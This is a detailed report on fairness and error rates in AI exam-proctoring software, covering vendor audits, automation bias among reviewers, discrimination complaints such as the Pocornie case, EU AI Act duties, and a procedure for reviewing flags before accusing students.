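The audit provides less evidence about whole test sessions, because it used single photographs. HackerRank ran the test itself, and BABL AI checked the work. The auditors warn that the amount and quality of the data were limited. The amount is also unclear, because the summary describes 100 pictures per category but lists 2,000 for most combinations of race and sex. Nobody tested whether errors differed by age or disability.

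The measure used in the audit can also make a large gap look small. An impact ratio divides one group's rate of good outcomes by that of the best-treated group, and American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Here the good outcome is not being flagged. In the earlier example, 79.4% of group B and 94.1% of group A are not flagged, so the ratio is 0.84 and the software passes. Yet it flags honest students in group B four times as often as those in group A. A university should ask for each group's flag rate.

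Proctorio still says that independent audits verify fairness in face detection, but *Dave Ernest on AI Proctoring and Equity* (Ernest, 2025), written for the company, gives no figures. It also mentions Proctorio's certification under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a university can't learn from the certificate how often the software misses a face.

Other publications that warn of bias often rely on the same evidence, so their warnings don't each count as a separate measurement. When Bulut and colleagues discussed demographic bias in proctoring in 2024, they used the Louisville study as their example. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024), which examined McMaster University's use of Respondus Monitor, cites that study and one by Respondus. The Commissioner recommended that McMaster assess the algorithm's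 possible effects on different groups, and the university agreed. Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew, of the University of Denver, advise instructors to switch off Respondus's face detection because they say it is likely to misread students of colour and those with basic equipment more often, but they give no rates.

None of these publications compares flag rates between groups in whole exams with a current product.

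### No reliable flag rates by disability

The evidence is weakest for disabled students. Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage* reports a claim by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that proctoring systems flag these students more often. The article opens with Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and other conditions. She had permission for breaks during a law school admission test, but her remote proctor told her she could not use the restroom. This was a serious failure to respect an agreed adjustment, but a person made the decision, so the case doesn't show how often software flags disabled students.

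Kwapisz and colleagues write that researchers have shown that proctoring technology flags disabled students unfairly. In one case from their sources, a proctoring system removed a student from a test for using a zoom function. Cases like this show how such flags can happen but don't establish how often they do.

The students most at risk of being flagged may be missing from the software's records. At McMaster, 34 students took exams with a human proctor on Zoom in 2020–21 as a disability adjustment, and 32 did so the following year. This protects them from automated flags, but if the software would have flagged these students most often, the university's remaining data will make the software look fairer to disabled students than it is.

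Treating all disabled students as one group can also hide large differences in how often they are flagged. Suppose 10% of the students with exam adjustments have a tic disorder, and the software flags half of those students but only 5% of everyone else. The rate for all students with adjustments is then 9.5%. That is less than twice the rate for students without adjustments, even though students with a tic disorder are flagged ten times as often. A conference abstract, *Challenges and assessing the effectiveness of reasonable adjustments in high stakes assessment*, names the difficulty of dividing candidates with disabilities into meaningful groups as a main obstacle to this kind of research.

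Measuring error rates for small groups of students requires a large study. If a condition affects 1% of students, researchers would need about 7,500 students to find 75 who have it, roughly enough to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 20%. Yoder-Himes and colleagues had a few students with disabilities such as vision impairments in their data, and concluded that a proper comparison would require a much larger data set from several institutions. Such a study would also have to record extra time and permitted breaks, or it would count agreed absences as suspicious behaviour.

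Respondus plans to test its models on a second release of Casual Conversations, which includes information on disability and physical attributes. Those tests could show whether the software misses the faces of people with a visible difference. They are less likely to show what happens when a student with ADHD shifts in her chair for two hours. That would require testing on whole exams, or on mock exams of the same length with paid volunteers. The volunteers should include students the university now sends to a human proctor.

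## Reviewing a flag before accusing a student

A false flag does little harm if the reviewer recognises it as false and drops it. Vendors point to this review when critics question their error rates. Proctorio calls its suspicion level "just a data point" and leaves the interpretation to the exam administrator. A spokeswoman for Honorlock, a competitor, says in The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022) that her company never definitively identifies cheaters and leaves that decision to the instructor and school.

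These statements are true in a narrow sense, since only the school can punish a student. But Coghlan and colleagues point out that if the software is supposed to find cheating that an attentive person would miss, its users have to trust its assessment to some extent. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained in 2021 that the companies advertised automatic detection of cheating while denying that their software decided anything. Human review protects an honest student only if someone watches the recording and is willing to conclude that the flag was wrong.

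### How many flags people review

In May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling services in which software flagged sessions and only the customer reviewed the flags (ProctorU, 2021). According to its own data, schools and testing bodies had reviewed about 11% of the sessions flagged by AI tools. The company's founder told The New York Times that teaching staff lacked the time, training or ability to review them properly.

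ProctorU also estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours, a workload it considered unreasonable. That is less than four minutes per student and covers only a small part of the video, which would take 150 hours to watch in full.

The company also sells human proctoring, so it had a commercial reason to publicise these figures. But auditors found a similar problem at the University of Iowa, which used Proctorio. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) reports that the university's online education department offered to review alerts for instructors in autumn 2019, and 73% of the instructors declined. The 14% review rate mentioned earlier covers only those instructors' courses. The department reviewed more than 90% of alerts in the courses it handled.

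If all instructors had about the same number of alerts, people reviewed a little over a third of the total. The university has since made departmental review the default.

Such figures don't establish the conclusion EFF draws from them, that teachers have clearly been punishing students without watching the videos. A teacher who ignores a flag does the student no harm, and neither ProctorU nor the Iowa auditors reported how many accusations followed unreviewed flags.

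Review by the vendor doesn't prove that a student cheated either. ExamSoft told the US Senate that trained people review its videos and that a second person reviews any discrepancies, but California's bar examiners upheld very few of the flags from its software.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a proctoring reviewer upholds a false flag. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a reviewer skips the recording of a cheater with a low suspicion score.

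The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Doubting a proctoring flag also takes extra work, because the reviewer has to watch more video than if they accepted it.

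The size of the effect varies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases but abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

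*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their real work. A full-time proctor may resemble those experts, but a biology teacher who opens a few recordings each term has had little practice interpreting glances.

A vendor's explanation of a flag may not be enough to help a reviewer judge it accurately. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026), a review of the research, finds that explanations are often not enough to make decisions more accurate, but that putting more effort into verification reduces uncritical acceptance.

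### How scores and highlights direct the review

The reviewers in the Twente experiment decided how closely to look based on the suspicion level. For levels from 21 to 30, for example, they clicked on the peaks in Proctorio's timeline. Bergmans and colleagues report that watching a whole recording was so boring that every reviewer switched to clicking the highlights.

Highlights can give a distorted picture of an exam even when each one is accurate. Suppose a student looks down for ten seconds on 24 occasions in a two-hour exam. She spends four minutes, or about 3% of the exam, looking down. If the software cuts a 20-second clip around each occasion, the reviewer watches eight minutes of video in which she looks down half the time. The reviewer won't see the long stretches in which she worked without looking down, so the student will appear far more restless than she was.

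Reviewers can miss cheating even if they watch all the footage. The Twente reviewers couldn't see anything below the students' chests, so a careful student could have used a phone or notes unnoticed. The room scans were often blurred or left out the desk.

### What proctors did with fake alerts

Duolingo tested its proctors by giving them alerts it knew to be false. *When Machines Mislead*, by Belzak and colleagues, describes two rounds of 170 exam sessions each. Proctors had already cleared every session, and the software had found no sign that the test takers were copying text as they typed. The researchers attached a fake copying alert to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them.

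In the first round, in early 2025, proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines, instructing proctors to stop counting irregular typing as corroboration, to look for an outside resource, and to uphold an alert only if the video showed suspicious behaviour. In the second round, in July, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

The real detector wrongly flags about 1% of people who aren't copying, or about 1,000 out of every 100,000. Review would spare many of them, but 500 would still face an accusation if reviewers rejected half of the false alerts, and 290 would if reviewers rejected 71%.

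The experiment had no comparison group in which proctors reviewed cleared sessions again without an alert, so some of the accepted alerts may reflect ordinary disagreement between proctors. Another drawback is that under the stricter guidelines, proctors rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%, and nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

Both versions of the guidelines listed irregular eye movements as corroboration. A proctor who expects to see copying may treat an ordinary glance as confirmation, but people also look away when they are composing a sentence.

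Rejection rates also differed by the test taker's nationality.

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 to 30 test takers. But the gap between Chinese and Western test takers in the first round is too large to explain by chance, and so is the gap between Indian and Western test takers in the second.

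### Who reviews the recording

*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) tested whether the gender, age or nationality of the proctor or the test taker influenced decisions about rule violations. Gender and age did not, but nationality may have. Proctors tended to find fewer violations among test takers of similar nationality to their own than among others.

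Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this than decisions based on human judgement alone, though the researchers say the difference needs more study. The experiment with fake alerts is a reason for caution, because the nationality gaps were still large even though every test taker had the same kind of alert. About 70% of the proctors in that experiment came from the Americas or Europe and 13% from Asia.

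Proctors also differ from one another. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024) studied how consistently Duolingo's proctors made decisions. Duolingo describes the variability they found as small to moderate, similar to that among emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. Pairs of proctors agreed more often about plagiarism than about whether someone had looked away too much. Disagreement about looking away later fell by more than half on one measure, which Duolingo credits to automated tools, monthly monitoring, and retraining for proctors whose decisions were unusual.

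More agreement among proctors doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. If the company retrains proctors who flag unusually few people for looking away, proctors will agree more even if the majority was too strict. About 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it found plagiarism, which could mean that the detector is good or that proctors defer to it.

### The Florida student

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a 17-year-old at Broward College, a community college in Florida, who took an online biology exam in February 2022. A few days later her professor, whom she had never met, emailed her that Honorlock had flagged her. The professor had reviewed the video and wrote that the student was "frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions", gave her a zero, and referred her to the dean.

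Unusually, the student received the evidence, a 50-second clip from a recording of about an hour. The clip covers about 1.4% of the exam, though the professor may have watched more.

| Claim | What the clip can establish |
|---|---|
| She looked down | It shows this. She seems to look down after reading each of four questions, once for as long as ten seconds |
| She looked down before answering | She answers none of the questions during the clip, so it doesn't show whether the looks helped her |
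| She was reading notes or a phone | The clip doesn't show what she was looking at. It could have been the table |
| She did this throughout the exam | The clip is too short, and it comes from the start, when students often read ahead |

Honorlock seems unlikely to have missed the face. It finds faces with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis tool, which detected a face with 99.9% confidence when the newspaper ran images from the video through it. The cause of the flag is less clear. Honorlock's president said that the software flags extra faces and faces that disappear. Looking down is neither of these, although a deeply bowed head might hide a face.

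The student told the dean and the professor that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. The college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", kept the zero and put a warning on her record. The exam rules forbade looking off-screen to read notes, but the clip can't show that she did this because no notes are visible in it.

A person made the decision, as Honorlock says, but the software had first picked out this student, and the decision rested on behaviour that honest people also show when a question is hard. The student is Black, and the researcher Joy Buolamwini told the newspaper that a machine's label can strengthen existing suspicions of students of colour, whether or not the software handles their faces well.

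The following procedure is for flags that might lead to an accusation. A reviewer can drop many of them after the first or second step.

### 1. Identify the event and the setting

The reviewer should find out which event the software recorded, since a rating of "high suspicion" doesn't identify one. She should also find out when the event happened, how long it lasted, what limit triggered the flag, and how much weight the event carried. She should then check the event against the exam's rules, since looking down means little if students could use scratch paper.

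This step exposes faces the software missed, dropped connections mistaken for behaviour, and scores that rose because an instructor changed the weights. It can't explain why a student really did look away. If the vendor won't say what "looking away" measures, the reviewer should use the flag only to find the moment in the recording.

### 2. Watch the rest of the recording and other exams

To correct for the software's highlights, the reviewer also needs to watch parts of the recording that the software did not pick. She can choose them before opening the file, for example the first minute of every ten, which comes to 12 minutes for a two-hour exam. It also helps to compare the recording with the student's earlier exams and with recordings of a few classmates working on the same question. In the Florida case, the student had already taken one exam in the course, and she had nearly 40 classmates.

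If the student looks down just as often in the unflagged minutes, the flagged look is normal for her. This comparison protects students with tics, habits or an oddly placed monitor, but a student who reads notes in every exam will also look consistent. A student may also behave differently from usual because she found this exam harder.

### 3. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Browser logs, answer timing, pasted text, identical unusual mistakes and forbidden materials can all support or weaken a suspicion. They are useful because they are independent of where the student looked. Suppose 2% of students cheat, so the odds that any one of them cheated are 1 to 49. One student keeps looking back at the same off-screen spot, which earlier had an invented likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 6 to 49, or an 11% chance that she cheated. If her answers also repeat odd errors from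 a leaked answer key, and such a match is 50 times as common among cheaters as among other students, the odds become 300 to 49, or 86%. About one in seven students with both kinds of evidence would still be innocent.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the two facts don't share an innocent cause. Fair (2023), in *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating*, describes a case in which they probably did. As an investigator for her university's honor council, she watched hours of video of a student who often looked up and to her right during about a dozen quizzes. The instructor argued that the student must have been searching for answers, because she looked away most in the quizzes on which she scored lowest and spent the most time on the questions where she looked away. Fair replied that these were the hardest questions, and that the student was trying to remember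 the answers and failing. Difficulty would explain the looks, the delays and the low marks, so the marks added little to the evidence of cheating.

Software meant to recognise AI-written text is poor corroboration too. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a test in which seven such detectors flagged more than half of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. A student flagged by both the proctoring software and a detector may therefore have done nothing wrong.

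This step removes accusations based on gaze alone, which, according to Fair, should never be enough. It will miss students who used notes without leaving a trace in their answers or the logs.

### 4. Ask a second reviewer who hasn't seen the score

The second reviewer should watch the video and write down a judgement before seeing the suspicion level, the coloured timeline or the first reviewer's opinion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. A stricter version would mix the flagged clip with clips of the same length from classmates' recordings, if privacy rules allow it. If the reviewer can't tell which one the software flagged, the behaviour probably isn't unusual.

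Burgess and colleagues recommend several reviewers of different backgrounds, which makes sense given the findings on nationality. If two reviewers each rejected 71% of false alerts and upheld 87% of genuine ones, and their errors were independent, both would uphold only 8% of the false alerts, but also only 76% of the genuine ones.

Real reviewers will do worse than the 8% suggests, because the same ambiguous video can mislead both. A blind second review catches errors that come from deferring to the score or from one reviewer's unusual strictness, but not errors that come from a belief both reviewers share, such as that honest students keep their eyes on the screen.

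### 5. Hear the student before deciding

The student should get the full recording, the flagged event and the software's settings, with enough time to review them. The Florida student received a zero before anyone had heard her side, so she had to overturn a decision that had already been made. An open question such as "What was on your desk?" is more useful than asking a student to explain a particular glance, which they may not remember.

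A flagged student may be able to point to a clock, a second monitor, a sibling at the door or a medical condition, and the university can often check this. Some cheaters will have a plausible story ready, while some honest students will be too nervous to explain themselves well or will only be able to say that they were thinking. That is an ordinary explanation, and a panel shouldn't count it against them.

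### 6. Record the reasons

The reviewer should write down what she saw, which settings applied, which parts of the recording she watched, what she did not check, and why she pursued or dropped the case. Unless she does this for dropped flags too, nobody can work out what share of flags were wrong, or whether one instructor or one group of students accounts for an unusual number of accusations. Fair suggests that universities also collect data on who was reported, by whom, and with what penalty.

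Written reasons let an appeal panel notice when an accusation rests only on the software's score or a student's glance. Over several terms, they can also show the kind of differences between reviewers that Duolingo monitors. They are less helpful to the first students affected, because a pattern becomes visible only after several cases, and a reviewer can write a careful justification for a wrong decision.

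## Meeting the law and answering a discrimination complaint

Robin Pocornie, the Dutch student mentioned earlier, complained that the software had trouble finding her face when she tried to take her exams. She wasn't accused of cheating. Her complaint led to a legal dispute over whether such errors amount to racial discrimination and who has to produce the data that would settle the question.

### The lamp and the failed logins

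Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when most exams took place online. Proctorio showed students the questions only after a webcam check had found a face. Pocornie said she regularly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", and that the software logged her out several times. According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), she eventually took her exams with a lamp shining in her face.

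The university's student ombudsman did not want to deal with Pocornie's complaint and failed to direct her to the right authority, as NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports. The university denied that the software discriminated. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch advocacy group, Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings aren't binding, and according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), it can't impose fines or award damages.

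### Why the university had to supply the evidence

A student normally can't prove what a face detector did, because she has no access to the model, the vendor's tests or other students' logs. European discrimination law deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The complainant must first present facts that make discrimination plausible, and the other side must then show that it didn't discriminate.

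In December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had presented enough evidence to presume discrimination, which no one had done there before in a case about an algorithm. The Institute's press release, republished as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives the reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her on some occasions, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. General research was enough at this stage because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software herself, and the EU's Court of Justice had allowed such evidence in similar cases.

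The university had replied with two kinds of evidence. One was an outside study that Proctorio had commissioned, which nobody could check because it was confidential. The other was the university's own log data, which didn't compare her sufficiently with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

So an institution that relies on a vendor's secret audit may find that it has no usable evidence when a student complains.

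### What settled the case

In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the Institute now accepted the university's log analysis. In the passages quoted by Times Higher Education, it found that Pocornie had no more problems during her exams than other students, and that skin colour had not caused the problems she did have. In one exam she had taken longer to get through the check and had needed to restart, which the Institute attributed to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses".

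Proctorio says the university's investigation covered 15 exams and that Pocornie got into each within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes. In a support chat at the time, she and a Proctorio agent concluded that her glasses were the problem, and she passed after adjusting or removing them. The company found no chat transcripts for her other exams and, because a failed check opens a chat automatically, infers that she always passed within two attempts.

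The login data don't show whether a student had to do anything extra for the software to find her face. If Pocornie switched on the lamp before logging in, a fast login shows only that the software could find her face with the lamp on. She and a classmate could have identical logs even though only she had to light her face.

The explanation about glasses also doesn't rule out skin colour as a factor. Glare may cause a detector to fail if it already has difficulty finding a dark face in weak light, while the same glasses cause no trouble for a paler student. To test each factor, the university could have asked her to repeat the webcam check in the same room, with and without the glasses and with and without the lamp. It would have needed the version of the software she had used, which is one reason to act on such a complaint quickly.

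### Why critics were dissatisfied

Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the outcome showed how hard it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objected in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that one of the university's own professors wrote the statistical report. The group had analysed the report and argued that it didn't show the software to be free of discrimination. It also regretted that the Institute had looked at Pocornie's case in isolation.

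In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, the human rights lawyer Jansen Reventlow (2023) criticised the Institute for excusing a university that had "mainly relied on the statements of Proctorio". According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the pandemic had put the university under pressure. A university that renews a contract in 2026 would have trouble using the pandemic as an excuse.

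Six days before the ruling, news appeared that a test by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had found Proctorio's face detection worked significantly less well on Black faces. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that three academics supported this conclusion and that Proctorio had refused to show its audit to the broadcaster. Proctorio objected, as it did to Satheesan's test, that none of the pictures came from a webcam, but this objection would be stronger if the company published a better test.

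As the critics say, the ruling doesn't clear the software. The Institute agreed, adding that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. But general research couldn't establish what had happened in Pocornie's exams.

### What one student's record can show

Suppose the webcam check wrongly fails in 2% of logins by students with pale skin and 10% of logins by students with dark skin. That would be a serious gap. Now take students who each sit 15 exams:

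| Failed checks in 15 exams | Pale skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 21% |
| One | 23% | 34% |
| Two or more | 4% | 45% |

More than half of the students with dark skin would have at most one failed check. If they complained separately, the university could truthfully tell each student that their record was not unusual. A record with exactly one failure would be somewhat more likely for a student with dark skin than for other students.

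With 100 students in each group, the university would expect about 30 failures in one and 150 in the other, and the gap would be obvious. One student's record can show that she was treated badly, or suggest what went wrong on a particular day, but it can't show whether the software disadvantages a group.

Even a clear gap between groups doesn't automatically break the law. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that it is often unclear how far computer scientists' ideas of fairness overlap with legal ideas of discrimination. A face detector applied to everyone would most naturally raise a question of indirect discrimination, which Americans call disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral burdens one group more. To justify the rule, the institution would have to show that it serves a legitimate aim and is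 proportionate, which is difficult if an alternative that didn't require a lamp was available.

### The complaint the university lost

The Institute did rule against the university on its handling of the complaint. The university waited seven months before dealing with it, and Ad Valvas reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) says more mildly that the university had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care". The university apologised and promised to review its procedures.

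An institution can therefore be at fault even if it wins the argument about the software. It should have one office that accepts complaints about proctoring, tells the student when to expect a reply, and has the authority to get logs from the vendor. That office should save the recording, the login attempts, the settings and the software version on the day the complaint arrives. While it investigates, it should also offer the student another way to take the next exam, so that she doesn't have to risk her marks on the disputed software again.

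In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, Proctorio's founder, Olsen, announced that the company was ending its contract with the university because of how the university had handled the complaint. Other customers learned that they could lose their supplier over a discrimination case.

### The AI Act's duties and the new date

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests, such as proctoring software.

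The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, delayed them for this category until 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay should ensure that the necessary technical standards and support are in place first.

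The Act separates the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. In proctoring, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the university. The slides *Artificial Intelligence, Gender Equality and algorithmic discrimination* (Lütz, 2026) list the main duties by article. The last column here applies them to proctoring.

| Duty | Who has it | What it could mean for proctoring |
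|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Vendor | Identify foreseeable harms, such as missed faces in dim rooms, and reduce them |
| Examine data for bias (Article 10) | Vendor | Check whether the training and test videos include enough dark skin, headscarves and facial differences |
| Keep records (Article 12) | Vendor | Build in logs from which somebody can later reconstruct a flag |
| Inform the user (Article 13) | Vendor | Tell the university what "looking away" measures and how accurate it is |
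| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | Vendor, with the university | Let reviewers overrule a flag, and warn them about automation bias |
| Be accurate (Article 15) | Vendor | State the error rates |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and private ones providing public services | Before first use, work out which students the software may harm and how |
| Explain decisions (Article 86) | University | Tell a penalised student what part the software played |

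Anyone who believes that a provider or deployer has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to demand documents and seek technical tests of a high-risk system. With these powers, a body in the Dutch Institute's position would not have to decide a case without seeing the audit.

The Act also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. VU Amsterdam took seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, so a university that took as long and kept logs for only six months could delete the evidence before examining it. An institution should also keep logs at least until its deadlines for complaints and appeals have passed.

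*AI Cards* (2024) shows what a vendor's risk file might contain. It documents an illustrative proctoring tool, Proctify, that analyses head pose, gaze direction and facial landmarks. The listed risks include lower accuracy for students with darker skin and more false alarms for students who wear glasses. A buyer has reason to be suspicious of a real file that mentions neither.

### Possible gaps in the Act

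A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination* lists "narrow procedural" and "preparatory" tasks among the exempt uses. A vendor might argue that its software only prepares recordings for a teacher, much as vendors already say that their flags are not decisions.

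The argument for exemption looks weak for a suspicion score. The score influences which students a teacher investigates, and the Act does not exempt systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data. A tool that only records when the webcam was unplugged is more likely to qualify.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also leaves a gap for older products. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline. A university therefore can't assume that the version it uses in December 2027 will comply.

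General AI models can also count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidance under which the high-risk duties apply to the provider of a multi-purpose system unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A lecturer who uploads exam recordings to an ordinary chatbot and asks who looked away may therefore be violating the chatbot's terms.

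### Emotion recognition and race detection

Article 5 of the Act, which already applies, prohibits emotion recognition in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Detecting a face or measuring a 30° head turn doesn't in itself infer an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover most of the methods described in this report.

Software that uses a student's face to label her nervous, stressed or frustrated is inferring an emotion, even if the vendor calls the result an "integrity signal". Labels such as "distracted" are harder to classify. A university should ask the vendor for a list of everything the software infers from the face, including results that teachers don't see, and refuse anything that describes a state of mind.

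Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race. This could affect the "racial detection feature" in the Respondus patent, which would lower the suspicion score of a student with dark skin when the video has poor contrast. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring contrast instead of detecting race, since poor contrast is what the detector has trouble with.

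Testing for bias is different from sorting students during an exam. To measure error rates by ethnicity, a vendor needs sensitive data about its test participants. The Act allows vendors to process this data under strict conditions, and Orrick notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing. It is therefore becoming harder for vendors to cite privacy law as a reason not to test for bias.

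A use that falls outside these bans can still be unlawful. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the Council of Europe, discrimination and data-protection law continue to apply. Both are already in force, regardless of what happens in December 2027.

### Two answers from data-protection law

In June 2021 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal allowed the University of Amsterdam, which is not Pocornie's university, to keep using Proctorio. Student councils and a student had asked for a ban. *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) contains the judgment and a commentary.

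The students argued that the software collected more data than necessary and that there were less intrusive methods, such as recording intermittently or blurring part of the picture. The court replied that partial recordings would make it harder to determine afterwards whether someone had cheated. It accepted that the pandemic had made online exams necessary and that some exams, especially those testing factual knowledge, had no workable substitute.

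The students also suspected that Proctorio used face recognition and eye tracking. The court said they had given no concrete evidence of this, and that the mere possibility wasn't enough. It also did not accept that video of a student is automatically sensitive data about race or religion, since the university wasn't trying to learn either from the video.

The students lost partly because they couldn't examine how the software worked, the same difficulty that had shifted the burden of proof in Pocornie's case. But they were challenging how much data the software collected and whether that data was needed, so the court didn't have to decide whether the face detection worked equally well for everyone. The judgment also depends heavily on campuses having been closed. The university had approved Proctorio only for the pandemic and only for exams without a suitable alternative, so the ruling does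 little to protect a university that proctors remotely for convenience.

The Italian data-protection authority reached the opposite result a few months later. It fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus, in part because it found that the software processed biometric data without a valid legal basis. The cases show why a university has to know whether its software only finds faces or also builds templates from them. They involved different products and evidence, so the opposite results don't mean that Dutch and Italian law disagree.

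In the McMaster University complaint described earlier, Ontario's privacy commissioner accepted that the university could collect information to proctor exams, but found fault with the notice it gave students and with Respondus's use of their data to improve its own products.

### Disability law in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act require most American colleges to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. ADA rules also require many admission and licensing exams to measure a person's ability rather than the effects of an impairment, unless the impairment affects the skill being tested. Few exams test the ability to sit still and look at a laptop, so this exception would rarely cover an impairment that affects only that ability.

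An adjustment for a student with tics might mean switching off head-movement tracking. A student who takes medicine or needs the toilet may need breaks that the software doesn't count as absences. A student with low vision needs the exam rules to allow her magnifier and the software not to block it.

Adjustments often fail because they don't reach the people or software running the exam. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a student whose test was delayed because nobody had passed her adjustments on to the proctoring system. They also note that disabled students may have more trouble installing such software. The disability office should enter the adjustment before the exam, check it in a practice session, and put a note where the reviewer will see it. Otherwise the student may only get to explain her condition after a flag has already worried her.

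Room scans pose a further legal risk for public universities. In 2022 a federal court ruled against Cleveland State University for scanning a student's bedroom by webcam before a test. The student's lawyer, quoted by Connecticut Public (2022), said this was apparently the first American decision to apply the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches to such scans. The ruling doesn't decide whether software may analyse a student's face.

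### The biometric-privacy suits

Students in Illinois have sued vendors and universities under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The act requires a company that scans someone's facial geometry to tell them why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and to get their written consent. People can sue over a violation without showing that it caused them any further harm.

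Lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) have rarely established what the software does with a face. Federal judges dismissed several suits against universities, including Northwestern and DePaul, because BIPA exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, and universities that administer student loans can qualify. Proctorio's *No Social Media Magic* says that the BIPA case against the company was also dismissed, while other proctoring companies remained defendants.

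A vendor that cites a dismissal should say why the judge dismissed the case. If it was because the defendant made student loans, the dismissal gives a buyer no information about biometric templates and wouldn't protect a vendor that doesn't make loans.

In December 2020, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a complaint against five proctoring companies, calling their data collection "invasive" and "deceptive". American litigation over proctoring has so far concerned consent and secrecy more than error rates.

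### What to demand before buying or renewing

Dijkgraaf (2022), then the Dutch education minister, told parliament that educational institutions are responsible for a safe and accessible environment free from discrimination. They can't pass that responsibility to a vendor, but they can use the contract to require what they need from the vendor to meet it, and they have far more influence before signing than after a student complains.

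The vendor should report how often the current version of its software misses faces and wrongly flags students, broken down by skin tone, sex, age and disability. It should measure these rates on whole exams, at the settings the university will use, and give the number of people in each group. Poorly lit recordings should be included, because some students will take their exams in poor light. Detecting that one group's error rate is double another's can take hundreds of honest students per group, which is a lot for one university but not for a vendor with millions of exams. The vendor should also provide new figures with each important update.

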